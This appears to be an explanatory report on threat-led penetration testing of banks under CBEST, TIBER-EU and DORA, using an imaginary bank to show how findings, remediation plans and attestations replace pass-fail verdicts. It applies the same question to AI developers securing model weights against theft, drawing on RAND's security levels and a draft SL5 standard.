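# Reporting findings instead of pass-fail verdicts in threat-led penetration testing, from banks to AI developers

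## How a threat-led penetration test works and what a verdict could be about

A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) is a controlled attack on an organisation's live systems. Skilled testers copy the methods of real attackers likely to target that organisation, and almost none of its staff know about the test. Financial authorities in the United Kingdom and the European Union have banks, insurers, trading venues and clearing houses go through such tests. The tested firm receives findings (what the testers did, which weaknesses they used and what needs repair) rather than a pass or fail. It then draws up a remediation plan and answers to its supervisors for the repairs.

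Elsewhere in security, people often want a pass-fail answer, so an assessor checks a product or company against a fixed standard and grants or refuses a certificate that customers and officials can rely on. The choice between the two approaches now matters outside finance too, because a government may want to test how well AI developers protect their model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

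### Three frameworks for attacking a bank

An ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in a single system. Testers might spend two weeks searching a bank's customer website for outdated software and badly configured servers, then hand over a list. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the EU's technical rules for threat-led tests, calls such work detailed and useful, but says it leaves out the full course of a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people, procedures and machines.

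A threat-led test starts with an attacker and something the attacker wants. A criminal group after money might send a forged email to a clerk, use the clerk's computer to reach a server, find an administrator's password there and get into the payment system. None of these steps needs a major technical flaw. The test shows whether the steps can be combined to reach the target and whether the defenders notice any of them.

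UK regulators have used CBEST, the oldest of the three frameworks, since 2014. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority run it together. The 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes three ways a test can come about: the regulators request one as part of normal supervision, a firm asks for one, or an incident prompts the regulators to check the repairs that followed. The guide offers a framework but no detailed method. It has no statutory force of its own, but firms take part because the request comes from their supervisors.

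The European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming, in May 2018 and revised it in January 2025. Each country decides whether to adopt it, and those that do publish a national version, such as TIBER-DE in Germany. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) lists telecommunications and utility companies as possible candidates, so the method is not specific to banks or other financial firms.

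The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation of December 2022, made this voluntary practice mandatory for the most important financial firms. It has applied since 17 January 2025, and the Commission's technical standards followed on 18 June 2025. The firms covered include systemically important banks, central counterparties, securities depositories, the largest trading venues and insurers, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the two preceding years. They must undergo a test at least every three years, unless their authority changes the interval or exempts them because their risk does not justify a test.

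DORA and TIBER-EU overlap because the legislators wanted DORA's technical standards to follow TIBER-EU. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, written for the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, explains that DORA and its standards set out what a test must achieve, while TIBER-EU describes how to do it. Only DORA and its standards are legally binding.

### Who takes part

The bank, not the authority, hires the testers who carry out the attack, known as the red team. It also hires a threat intelligence provider, a company that studies who might attack the bank and how. A few insiders, the control team (CBEST calls it the control group), manage the test and keep it secret. The bank's defenders, the blue team, normally learn of the test only after the attack has ended. Under TIBER-EU and DORA, the authority appoints a test manager and at least one alternate, who oversee the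 test and check that everyone follows the rules.

A bank that hires its own red team could be tempted to choose a lenient one, so the EU's standards set minimum qualifications. Apart from exceptional cases, an external red team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each, and the company must supply five references from earlier work. The bank must show this evidence to the test manager before signing a contract, and it may not sign if the authority considers the provider unfit. Some firms, though not significant banks, may use their own employees as testers.

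The European Commission also strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers out of the supervision of the same bank during the test, partly because the test should be a chance to learn. In Britain, by contrast, a CBEST regulatory team includes supervisors as well as cyber specialists, and the regulator uses the results to form a view of the firm's security.

The test is kept secret to make it realistic. Staff who expected an attack would watch their screens more closely than usual, and the result would reflect the warning as much as the defences. The participants therefore use a code name for the test wherever they can, and the control team stays as small as possible. Its members are high enough in the escalation chain to learn of any detection, so if an analyst spots the intruders and wants to call the police, the team can stop the call without revealing the test.

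### From the scope to the end of the attack

A bank that receives a written notification from its authority under DORA has three months to deliver the first documents, such as a project plan and the code name, and six months to deliver the scope. The scope lists the bank's critical or important functions, which are roughly those whose failure would seriously damage its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. It also names the systems behind each function that the test will cover. The ECB considers ten functions per firm an adequate maximum. The bank's board approves the scope, and then the authority does.

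The control team sets at least one flag, a target that the red team will try to reach, for every system in scope. The imaginary bank might include its payment system and choose as a flag the ability to create a large transfer without authorisation. That flag concerns the system's integrity. A flag on the customer database would more likely concern confidentiality, meaning whether the red team can access records it shouldn't see. The red team may try to reach a flag through any part of the bank's IT. For example, it may reach the payment system through parts that have nothing to do with payments.

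The threat intelligence provider then works for about four to six weeks. It collects what a real attacker could find out: leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, vulnerable software, indiscreet posts by employees, and data for sale on the dark web. It also profiles the groups likely to attack this bank and proposes scenarios in which they do. The intelligence report must include one scenario that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. The leader of the control team picks at least three of the proposed scenarios. At most one of those chosen, which TIBER-EU calls scenario-X, may depart from known threats and explore a possible future attack.

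The red team spends another two or three weeks turning the scenarios into a test plan. The plan covers the expected attack routes, the techniques the testers may and may not use, and the help they might need. The attack begins once the control team and the authority have approved the plan, and under DORA it must last at least 12 weeks.

During those weeks the red team studies the bank, prepares its tools, breaks in, moves from system to system and tries to reach the flags. If one route closes, the testers should depart from the plan and look for another, as a capable attacker would. They report to the control team and the test manager at least once a week. The control team can halt the test if it threatens to damage a live system. The ECB and the Commission both warn that these tests can cause crashes, interrupted services and lost data.

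The red team sometimes gets stuck. It has a deadline and must obey the law, while real attackers may have months to prepare and ignore the law. The control team can then give the testers a leg-up, such as an account on the internal network, so that they can test the later stages of the attack. Suppose nobody at the imaginary bank falls for the forged emails. Without a leg-up, the testers would learn a great deal about email but nothing about the payment system. With one, they start from inside the network, as if an employee had opened the attachment. The ECB rules out leg-ups that hand over the flag or switch off security controls, and the testers must log every leg-up they receive.

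If the blue team detects the red team beyond doubt, the control team proposes a way to continue the test in secret. As a last resort, attackers and defenders can continue together in a limited form of purple teaming, and that time still counts towards the 12 weeks. The control team, the testers, the intelligence provider and the test manager agree on when the attack ends. The head of the control team then tells the blue team about the test. By then, ten or eleven months may have passed since the notification.

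### Three questions that a yes or no could answer

People who ask whether a bank "passed" such a test may want to know whether the red team reached a flag, whether everybody conducted the test properly, or whether the bank is secure enough. Much confusion about pass-fail verdicts comes from mixing up these questions.

Under DORA, the testers' report must list the flags they reached, the flags they did not reach, and any leg-ups they were given. A test without an overall grade therefore still contains many yes-or-no results, each about one attack. Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. If the red team gets into the payment system without help, a working route existed, and a criminal could have taken it too. If the red team fails, the bank may have good defences, or the testers may have run out of time or tried the wrong route. A flag reached after a leg-up falls between these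 cases, because it shows that the inner defences failed but not how hard it would have been to get that far without help.

The second thing a verdict could be about is the conduct of the test, on which EU authorities do give a formal yes or no. If the test followed the rules, the authority issues an attestation confirming this, which other EU authorities can recognise. The test manager can invalidate a TIBER-EU test if, for example, a provider repeatedly fails in its role, somebody cheats or the secrecy breaks down. The bank then gets no attestation, although it may continue the attack to learn from it. The attestation does not depend on how well the defences held. A bank still receives one if it loses every flag in a properly run test, but should not if it repels every attack because an insider tipped off the blue team.

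The events of a test cannot alone settle whether the bank is secure enough. Somebody also has to decide which attackers the bank should withstand, what it must protect, and how much risk may remain. A pass-fail verdict in the full sense is a judgement on that question, and the ECB declines to give one, writing that a test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'". The ECB is a little less categorical in its guide for large banks, where the aim of a test is "not simply" to indicate whether a bank meets the requirements, but also to show the bank its strengths and weaknesses. These are probably the requirements on testing, since the same guide ties the refusal of an attestation to breaches of DORA's testing rules and never to weak defences.

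Pass-fail certification would require a judgement on whether the tested organisation is secure, because people who rely on a certificate want to know whether their money or data is safe. They cannot learn that from an attestation.

### Model weights, and why nobody can call a copy back

The weights of a large AI model are the many parameters that training adjusts until the model performs well. The US research organisation RAND (2024) wrote a report on how AI developers can prevent the theft of weights, which it focused on because they are the product of nearly all the computing power, data and research that go into an advanced model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

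To use stolen weights, a thief needs enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model such as GPT-4 at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse and block accounts, but it cannot do this for a stolen copy running on someone else's machines.

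A thief steals weights by copying them, so the developer still has its own copy and may notice nothing. Once the file has left, changing passwords or fixing the vulnerability does not help, because the thief can store copies anywhere or publish them. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Banks also suffer irreversible losses when customer records are stolen. But a bank can cancel a card or restore a damaged database from a backup, while a developer has no equivalent remedy for stolen weights.

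The weights of leading models run to terabytes, which helps defenders because files that large are slower to move and easier to monitor than a password or an idea.

### RAND's five security levels

Calling a system "secure enough" means little unless you say who the attacker is. For model weights, RAND did this by defining five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to the strongest kind of operation that a system at that level should stop.

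| Level | Attacks that the system should stop | Who might carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no specific target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority work |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates, and insider threats | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
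| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, when they put a target first |

The levels build on each other, so a developer at SL3 has also put the measures of SL1 and SL2 in place. For each level, RAND lists the measures it considers a minimum, based on the literature and interviews with 32 experts. These include red teaming, which first involves outside testers at SL2. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite external team with substantial funding, access to design and code, and a brief that covers insider threats. Such a test is one of many measures, alongside encryption, guarded data centres and limits on who may access the weights.

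RAND calls the lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says that judging which real systems meet the requirements is difficult and even controversial. The experts agreed fairly well on what weaker attackers can do, but much less on what states can do. A verdict that a system meets SL4 or SL5 would therefore be less reliable than a verdict that it meets SL1, and a mistake at those higher levels would do the most harm.

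The top of the scale has since received the most attention. A non-profit task force, founded in March 2025 with participants from AI developers, government and data-centre companies, published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, expertise years ahead of public knowledge and the support of a state's infrastructure.

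No penetration test comes near that. The smallest external red team that normally satisfies DORA has three members, who put in 36 person-weeks over 12 weeks. If "years" means two, the SL5 attacker puts in 104,000, almost 3,000 times as much. Larger teams narrow the gap, as do leg-ups such as an account on the internal network, which can replace months of work. Some methods remain off limits. RAND's 38 ways to steal weights include bribing and extorting staff, but the ECB wants contracts with testers to forbid bribery and blackmail. Testers can simulate what a bribed engineer might do, but they cannot find out which engineers would accept a bribe.

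For security, Thiergart and colleagues rely mainly on how the system is built. Their design keeps the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should stop terabytes of weights from leaving even if all other defences fail. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They define SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers, which falls short of a guarantee. Large questions remain open, including whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against a state. The IFP, a US think tank, has called on the US government to help keep SL5 achievable through work on hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations.

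RAND extended the framework in July 2026. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out five parallel levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. Such knowledge can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so they emphasize dividing it among people who each know only a part. RAND's 2024 levels for weights have not changed.

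The leading developers' positions on that scale are harder to find out. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker could offer only a personal estimate because nobody states the levels publicly. The speaker also mentioned that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

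## How the three frameworks close a test without a grade

None of the three frameworks gives the bank a pass or fail verdict, and closing a test can take longer than a 12-week attack. Under TIBER-EU and DORA, the bank, the testers and the defenders have up to 18 weeks to write, compare and discuss their reports, and the authority needs more time to check them. CBEST leaves less time for the reports, but the UK regulators then track the repairs for six months to a year, sometimes longer.

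### The imaginary bank's calendar

Suppose the imaginary bank is a large euro-area bank that the ECB supervises directly, so the ECB is also the authority for its test. The ECB sent the notification letter on 4 May 2026, and the red team attacked from 7 January to 31 March 2027, exactly 12 weeks. The test covered three systems with one flag each.

The testers reached the flag in the payment system, but only with a leg-up. Their forged emails fooled nobody, so after three weeks the control team gave them an ordinary employee's account. With it they found an administrator's password in a file on a shared drive, logged in to the payment server and showed that they could create a large transfer without authorisation. They could not reach the customer records because the database opens only for staff who plug in a physical security key. They ran out of time before gaining control of the online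 banking servers.

| Date | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | The attack ends and the blue team learns of the test | |
| 28 April | The red team delivers its report | 4 weeks from the end of the attack |
| 9 June | The blue team delivers its report; both teams have replayed the attack and held a joint exercise | 10 weeks from the end of the attack |
| 30 June | The ECB gives notice that both reports are complete | No fixed limit |
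| 25 August | The bank delivers a summary report and a remediation plan | 8 weeks from the notice |
| Autumn | The ECB approves the summary and issues the attestation | No fixed limit |

The European Commission's technical standards set the periods of four, ten and eight weeks, but their articles on closure set no deadlines for the authority. The bank is hypothetical, and so are the three weeks that the ECB takes in June, which lengthen the closing phase to 21 weeks.

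### Two accounts of the same attack

The red team writes its report first, listing the flags and leg-ups, the routes and techniques that failed, any departures from the test plan, and any reactions the testers noticed from the defenders. They also describe each weakness and how critical it is, analyse the root causes of the attacks that succeeded, and recommend repairs in order of priority.

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the testers also sort each finding by complexity and by the area of security it concerns: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them or recovering. When they decide how critical a weakness is, they can consider how close it is to an important system and what an attacker could do next, as well as its technical rating. At the imaginary bank, for example, the password in a text file was an ordinary flaw, but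 it gave access to the payment server.

The testers should also record how skilled the attacker had to be. The ECB gives the example of a test that imitates a nation state when an intermediate hacker with existing tools would have succeeded. RAND's security levels for model weights rest on a similar idea. A test can show that a bank's defences are too weak to keep an intermediate hacker out of the payment system, but it can't show that they are strong enough, because even if the red team needed all its skill, somebody less skilled may know an easier way in.

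In the report, the testers describe what they did and estimate how much further they could have gone. They keep their advice on individual weaknesses separate from their advice on root causes. Their analysis of causes is provisional, for the two teams to debate later. They also list any hacking tools that may remain on the bank's computers so that the bank can remove them.

The report could help criminals attack the bank, so the ECB wants testers to use the code name instead of the bank's name and to register every copy. The bank keeps the report and shares it with the test manager, who can ask for a version without sensitive details. The bank must at least let the test manager read the full text on its premises.

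The blue team then has six weeks to write its own account. For each step the red team describes, the blue team records which actions it detected and adds the matching log entries. It also assesses the red team's findings and recommendations and analyses the causes itself, which gives it a chance to disagree.

At the imaginary bank, the red team wrote that nobody noticed its login to the payment server on 18 February. But the blue team's logs contain an alert from that night, which an analyst closed because a routine program uses the same account every night. So the bank already has a system that can detect the intrusion, but it lacks a way to tell the nightly program from a person who has stolen the program's password. With only the red team's report, the bank might have bought another detection product without fixing this problem.

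### The replay and the joint exercise

Both teams then meet to review, step by step, what each side did during the attack. They also discuss how the bank might fix the weaknesses and what the testers could have achieved with more time and money. The test manager attends if possible.

A purple-teaming exercise follows, on topics the two teams choose together. It can be a tabletop discussion or a technical session on live systems, and it can cover attacks that the red team had no chance to complete. The imaginary bank's exercise covers online banking. It may well uncover weaknesses there, but it can't show whether the defenders would have noticed a real intruder, because they already know the red team is attacking.

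The blue team's report and both exercises are due on 9 June, but the European Commission wants everyone to have both reports before the replay. In practice, the blue team has to finish its report well before the formal deadline.

Next the test manager decides, yes or no, whether the two reports contain everything the standards require. The ECB's notice of 30 June means that they do, and it starts the eight weeks for the bank's own documents. Meanwhile, the bank's teams, the testers and the intelligence provider give each other feedback on how they handled the test. Feedback from the test manager is optional.

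### The summary report

By 25 August the bank has to deliver two documents. One, the summary report, is for people who took no part in the test, mainly senior managers and officials. It covers the whole test, from the choice of scope to the flags, detections, leg-ups and main weaknesses, and ends with an outline of the repairs.

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025), the bank leaves out technical details that would help an attacker but explains the main findings and their likely causes. It should also mention controls that the red team could not get around. The imaginary bank can therefore write that its security keys protected the customer records.

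The summary can also include the testers' view of the bank's general state of security, which is the closest the EU documents come to an overall judgement. But the testers have no scale or threshold for it, and the authority receives it as a comment in a document the bank has written about itself.

### The remediation plan, with one finding written out

The remediation plan is a working document for the bank's managers and supervisors. The European Commission requires the plan to give the same information for every finding: the shortcoming, its root cause, the proposed measures with their priority and expected completion, the staff or departments responsible, and the risks of not fixing it. If a fix could cause problems, the bank must describe those risks too.

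The password on the shared drive could appear in the imaginary bank's plan like this:

| Required content | Entry |
|---|---|
| Shortcoming | A file on a shared drive contained the password of an administrator account on the payment server. Every employee could open the drive. From an ordinary employee's account, the red team read the password, logged in to the server and showed that it could create a large transfer without authorisation. |
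| Root cause | The bank manages its employees' passwords but made nobody responsible for passwords that programs use. Engineers had no approved place to keep them and wrote them into files. Analysts could not tell whether a program or a person was using the account. |
| Measures, priority and completion | Priority: critical. (1) Change the password and delete it from the file: done on 2 April 2027. (2) Search all shared drives for other passwords and change them: 30 September 2027. (3) Raise an alarm when a program's account logs in from an employee's computer: 31 October 2027. (4) Move all such passwords to an encrypted store that changes them regularly: 31 March 2028. |
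| Responsible | Head of IT infrastructure for measures 1, 2 and 4; head of security monitoring for measure 3. |
| Risk of not acting | Anyone who takes over a single employee's account could reach the payment system and move money. |
| Risk of acting | Overnight payment runs depend on these passwords and could fail when they change. The bank will try each change on a test system first and carry it out at a weekend. |

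The first measure closes the hole that the testers used. The others address why it existed, and similar holes that the testers may never have seen. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) gives a comparable example in which a bank must update the machines where the testers found old software and also improve how it updates machines in general. The ECB also asks for a management-level owner of the whole plan, and for closure dates that reflect how critical each finding is.

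The bank changed the password two days after the attack ended, long before the plan was due, and could have acted even earlier. If a red team finds something that puts a bank in imminent danger, the ECB expects the control team to raise it at once so the bank can fix it, while revealing no more about the test than necessary.

The ECB allows a bank to leave a weakness open for the time being if it is prepared to accept the risk, or if the repair would cost far more than it is worth, but the bank has to justify the decision. Suppose the testers also found that they could read the staff canteen's menu server, which the bank plans to switch off next year. The bank could list the weakness, explain that the server connects to nothing important, and leave it unrepaired until then.

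### Approval

The documents are unclear on whether an authority has to approve the remediation plan. Under the European Commission's standards, a bank submits its summary report "for approval" but only provides its plan. In one passage of the TIBER-EU framework, the ECB writes that the authority approves both before issuing the attestation, but the table of responsibilities at the end lists approval only for the summary. In its guide for large banks, the ECB again mentions approval only for the summary and leaves it to the bank's supervisors to assess the plan.

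This probably makes little difference for a bank, since a supervisor who finds the plan too weak can take the matter up anyway. It would matter more where the test manager has no supervisor to back it up. An authority that copied the Commission's standards word for word would receive a remediation plan, but those articles would give it no express power to reject a bad one.

### What the attestation contains

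The template in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) takes the notification letter as the start of the test and the delivery of the summary as its end. Based on that template and the list in the Commission's standards, the imaginary bank's attestation would include:

- the dates of the test, 4 May 2026 to 25 August 2027, and the length of the attack, 84 calendar days;
- the functions in scope, and any of them that the red team did not test;
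- any other financial firms, outside technology companies and authorities that took part;
- whether the bank used its own employees as testers, and whether it hired providers who fell short of the usual criteria;
- the documents that the ECB examined, among them both teams' reports, the summary and the remediation plan.

The attestation has no place for the authority to enter flags, weaknesses or their severity. A customer who somehow saw the imaginary bank's attestation would learn that the bank had tested its payment system, but not that the testers got into it.

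The customer would also learn nothing about the repairs. The ECB examines the plan before it signs, but the plan consists largely of work the bank has promised to do. If the attestation arrives in October 2027, the bank's new password store won't be due for another five months. The attestation can still have legal weight. The ECB advises authorities to check whether it counts as an administrative decision under national law, in which case someone could appeal against it.

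The ECB expressly rules out a pass or fail, but the EU's binding rules are less explicit. The European Commission's articles on closing the test, the remediation plan and the attestation, and its annexes on what each document must contain, only imply that there is no grade. They call the test a learning experience, link the attestation to compliance with the testing requirements, and leave out of the attestation anything from which a reader could work out a grade. An authority that wanted to add its own grade would find no place for it in these documents, but no express prohibition either.

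### When the ECB refuses an attestation

A bank can still be refused an attestation. During a test of a large bank, the test manager keeps checking whether the bank complies with DORA's rules and warns the head of the control team if a breach looks likely, so that the bank can correct the problem. If the problem persists, the test manager reports it to the central testing team at the ECB. That team can escalate it further, or end the test and make the bank repeat it. In exceptional cases, the ECB refuses the attestation and formally notifies the bank of the refusal and possible next steps. The test then does not count as the one that DORA requires, so the bank presumably still has to complete one.

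Suppose a member of the imaginary bank's control team had told a friend in the blue team about the test in February. As soon as the control team suspected this, it would have had to inform the test manager, who could have concluded that the bank no longer met the conditions for an attestation. The bank would have been working on the test for nine months by then, so a refusal would be a heavy sanction. The European Commission requires control teams to cover the loss of the attestation in their risk assessment, including through breaches of confidentiality or unethical conduct.

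### CBEST's scores

CBEST comes closer to grading than the EU frameworks because outside specialists score two of the firm's capabilities. The threat intelligence provider scores how well the firm gathers and uses information about possible attackers, and the testers score how well it detects and responds to attacks. Both wait until the attack is over to do their scoring, since sudden questions about the firm's defences could alert staff to the test.

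The firm first rates its own threat intelligence work on a series of indicators and collects evidence for each rating. The provider reviews and challenges these ratings, partly based on what it expects from similar firms, and the two agree on final scores. The testers follow broadly the same procedure for detection and response, and interview the people who monitor the firm's systems and handle incidents. A specialist certified by CREST, the body that accredits CBEST providers, has to vouch for the evidence and the scores.

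The Bank of England says that this is not self-certification and that firms cannot vet the results before the regulators receive them. That is slightly at odds with a procedure in which the firm proposes its own scores and helps to settle them. Still, the provider needs to keep its CBEST accreditation, which gives it some reason not to accept generous ratings without challenge.

Testers under STAR-FS, another scheme for UK financial firms, rate some indicators of detection and response as low, medium or high, according to the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Detection & Response Capability Assessment Guide* (2024). Those ratings and CBEST's scores are grades in the ordinary sense, but they do not add up to a pass-fail verdict, because they cover only part of a firm's security and because the Bank of England sets no minimum score in its account of either CBEST assessment.

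A bank's score for one capability may not reflect how well it withstands an attack overall. If the imaginary bank were in London, the testers might give it a low score for detection because an analyst closed the one alert that mattered, even though the security keys kept them away from the customer records. Another bank might spot every intruder and still lose the money because its staff react too slowly. The Bank of England is also cautious about the scores, offering them as an objective assessment of a firm's capability only "to the extent that CBEST can be used for such an assessment".

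### CBEST's workshop and agreed plan

The UK regulators see results sooner than their EU counterparts. The testers normally deliver a draft report within two weeks of the end of the attack, or by 14 April 2027 for the imaginary bank in London. The detection and response scores are due in the same two weeks. The testers remove names, addresses and technical evidence from the report before the regulators receive it.

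The regulators then call a review workshop with the firm's control group, the testers and the intelligence provider. The testers show how far they got in each scenario and say how much further they think they could have gone. They also mention attacks that lay outside the test, such as flooding the firm's systems with traffic, so that the firm can examine these separately. The two providers present their scores, and the control group begins the discussion of repairs. It can also raise any errors it thinks are in the draft report. The participants must also confirm that the testers covered the agreed scope.

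After the workshop, the control group drafts a remediation plan on the regulators' template. The plan addresses the weaknesses the testers found and should also include improvements in the areas where the firm scored worst. If the imaginary bank scored low on detection, its plan would have another entry, perhaps to train the analysts who work at night.

The firm and the regulators then meet to discuss the draft. At this point in its guide, the Bank of England notes that CBEST "is not a pass/fail test", then explains that the regulator gives feedback on the plan and all parties agree on revisions. The wording suggests a negotiation, but an unequal one, because the regulator also supervises the firm. In the guide's table of responsibilities, the regulator accepts the plan, and an executive at the firm is accountable for it.

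The final plan has to translate technical findings into business risks that the board can understand. It includes both quick repairs and longer-term changes. The firm should also use the findings to check systems that were not part of the test. For example, the imaginary bank would look for stray passwords in its mortgage and insurance departments, which no red team has tested.

None of the CBEST steps in that table corresponds to the EU attestation. Instead, the Bank of England lists minimum criteria that a test must meet to be recognised as a CBEST assessment, including the use of accredited providers, live systems and current threat intelligence. The regulators monitor whether these criteria are met throughout the test.

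### Following the repairs

The closing phase of CBEST includes the supervision of repairs. The firm reports its progress and officially confirms when it completes each measure, while the regulators review the work as they would any other supervisory matter. The Bank of England expects this to take six to 12 months, or longer if the plan requires. If the imaginary bank and its regulators agreed the plan at the end of May 2027, they would still be in touch about it in November, and probably until the password store was ready the following March.

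A TIBER-EU test, by contrast, formally ends with the attestation, and repairs continue outside the test. For large banks, the ECB hands the follow-up to the Joint Supervisory Team, the group of officials responsible for the bank, which assesses the results and uses them in its regular supervision. The Commission's articles on closure and remediation leave the dates to the remediation plan and set no tracking period like CBEST's six to 12 months.

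Supervisors who were not present at the test could easily misread its results, for instance by comparing banks on how many flags they lost. The European Commission therefore wants supervisors to work closely with the test managers on the summary and the plan, so that they understand the findings correctly. The ECB reminds them that tests are "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments" and asks them to follow up with that in mind.

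Other firms see some of the lessons, without names. The UK regulators publish an annual thematic report on recent CBEST findings, which is intended to benefit the whole financial sector (Bank of England, 2024). The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, contributes its view. The Bank of England (2025) report draws on tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructures. In the EU, the authorities also look for common weaknesses across their TIBER tests and may pass anonymised findings to a knowledge centre at the ECB. The imaginary bank's competitors might learn from such findings that passwords in shared files are a common problem, and check their own drives.

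## The case for withholding a verdict

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, started the first TIBER programme in 2016, two years before the ECB published its European version. It wanted each bank to learn from realistic attacks and from the other banks. Hielkema and Kleijmeer (2019), two DNB officials, write in *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* that DNB made participation voluntary partly to show that it trusted the banks. DNB also kept the programme's staff separate from its supervisors and took part in the pilot round itself. Some people worried that findings would lead to immediate supervisory measures, which might have made banks less willing to allow a daring test.

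DNB and the Bundesbank, the Dutch and German central banks, write in their *TIBER Short Read* that nobody can "pass" or "fail" a TIBER test and that its goal is a learning experience. They contrast it with the compliance-based assessments that the financial sector mainly relied on before attacks such as the one on Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. A compliance assessor might ask whether a bank has a rule against sharing passwords, while a red team tests whether an intruder can get hold of one. The result of the red team's test depends on who the intruder is and how long they have to look.

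DORA has since made the tests compulsory for many firms, but learning is still the stated aim. DNB uses TIBER-EU for both voluntary and mandatory tests, and its objectives include a better learning experience for the firms. DNB's *Test Summary Report* template (June 2026) asks for the main observations and lessons, partly so that officials can spot trends across the sector.

The Bank of England doesn't declare a pass or fail in CBEST either, even though Hielkema and Kleijmeer describe CBEST as a programme that supervisors drove and expected firms to comply with. So the case for withholding a verdict can't depend only on a voluntary, trusting relationship between banks and their authority.

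### Learning, snapshots and causes

Learning is a good reason to report findings, but it doesn't rule out a grade. A driving examiner can explain a candidate's mistakes and still decide whether to pass them. A bank could likewise receive both a detailed report and a grade, and still write a remediation plan.

The snapshot argument has a similar gap, because a test can capture a single moment and still produce a verdict. The ECB calls its tests snapshots, and the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which brings together three financial trade associations, agrees. In *A Framework for Threat-Led Penetration Testing in the Financial Services Industry* (2020), GFMA says that such tests show vulnerabilities at one moment and warns against judging a firm's security by them alone. The document isn't a neutral source, since financial firms helped to write it and firms like them would receive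 the grades. A vehicle inspection is also a snapshot, but the inspector still passes or fails the car, and everybody understands that the brakes may wear out later.

A vehicle inspection can give a pass or fail because the inspector can check all the brakes against a fixed limit. A red team tries only a handful of routes through a large network, and it picks them differently at each bank. This partial and inconsistent coverage is a stronger objection to giving a pass than the risk that the result will go out of date.

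Causes also matter more than grades for a practical reason. Drawing on 13 assessments in 2025, the Bank of England warns that quick repairs often leave underlying weaknesses in place, such as poor records of a firm's own equipment or weak control over who can log in. It wants firms to check that a repair works and has reduced the risk, which a grade wouldn't help them do.

A grade might not separate the good firms from the bad. The Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics in the 2025 tests, or about 36 per test if they all come from the same 13 assessments. If a pass required every step of an attack to fail, probably few or none of these firms would have passed. Regulators would still have to read the findings to decide which successes count.

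### Why two banks' results are hard to compare

Suppose a second bank goes through a test in the same months as the first. This bank is mainly worried about disloyal employees, so its testers start with an IT administrator's account, and they reach all three flags within five weeks. The first bank lost only one flag, but its testers started outside with no account. Nobody could tell from the number of flags which bank has the better defences.

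The rules deliberately allow such differences. In a CBEST insider scenario, the testers and the firm agree on the account's profile and access rights, according to the Bank of England. The testing phase usually takes about 14 weeks but should last longer if the scope requires it. CBEST tests may leave out physical attacks, while the ECB allows testers to enter a building and plant a device if the bank consents and the testers stay within the law.

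Under TIBER-EU, the bank also decides how much to tell the testers about its people and systems. In the ECB's experience, banks gain more from a test when they share more relevant information. But testers who know the network well will probably reach the flags sooner, so the bank keenest to learn may get the worst-looking result.

Test results also depend on who the testers are. DNB had one team gather intelligence and another carry out the attack because, as Hielkema and Kleijmeer explain, a red team may favour methods it knows from earlier tests. Separating the two jobs reduces that bias in the scenarios, but two red teams could still get different results at the same bank because their skills differ.

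An authority that wanted comparable grades could remove some of this variation. GFMA recommends that industry and regulators develop attack scenarios for the whole sector, and after its pilot round DNB began to produce general threat intelligence centrally, which made the testers' imitations of attackers more consistent. An authority could go further and send the same team, with the same scenarios and the same starting account, to every bank, but it would then learn less about attackers with a particular reason to target each one. Results are therefore hard to compare partly because the tests are realistic, and an authority could choose to give up some realism for comparability.

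### What a leg-up does to the result

Leg-ups make the flags harder to interpret. DNB introduced them to save time for the later stages of an attack. GFMA, which uses the British term de-chaining, adds that a leg-up can also simulate the failure of a control. For instance, the testers might receive an employee's account to find out what would happen if someone opened a malicious attachment.

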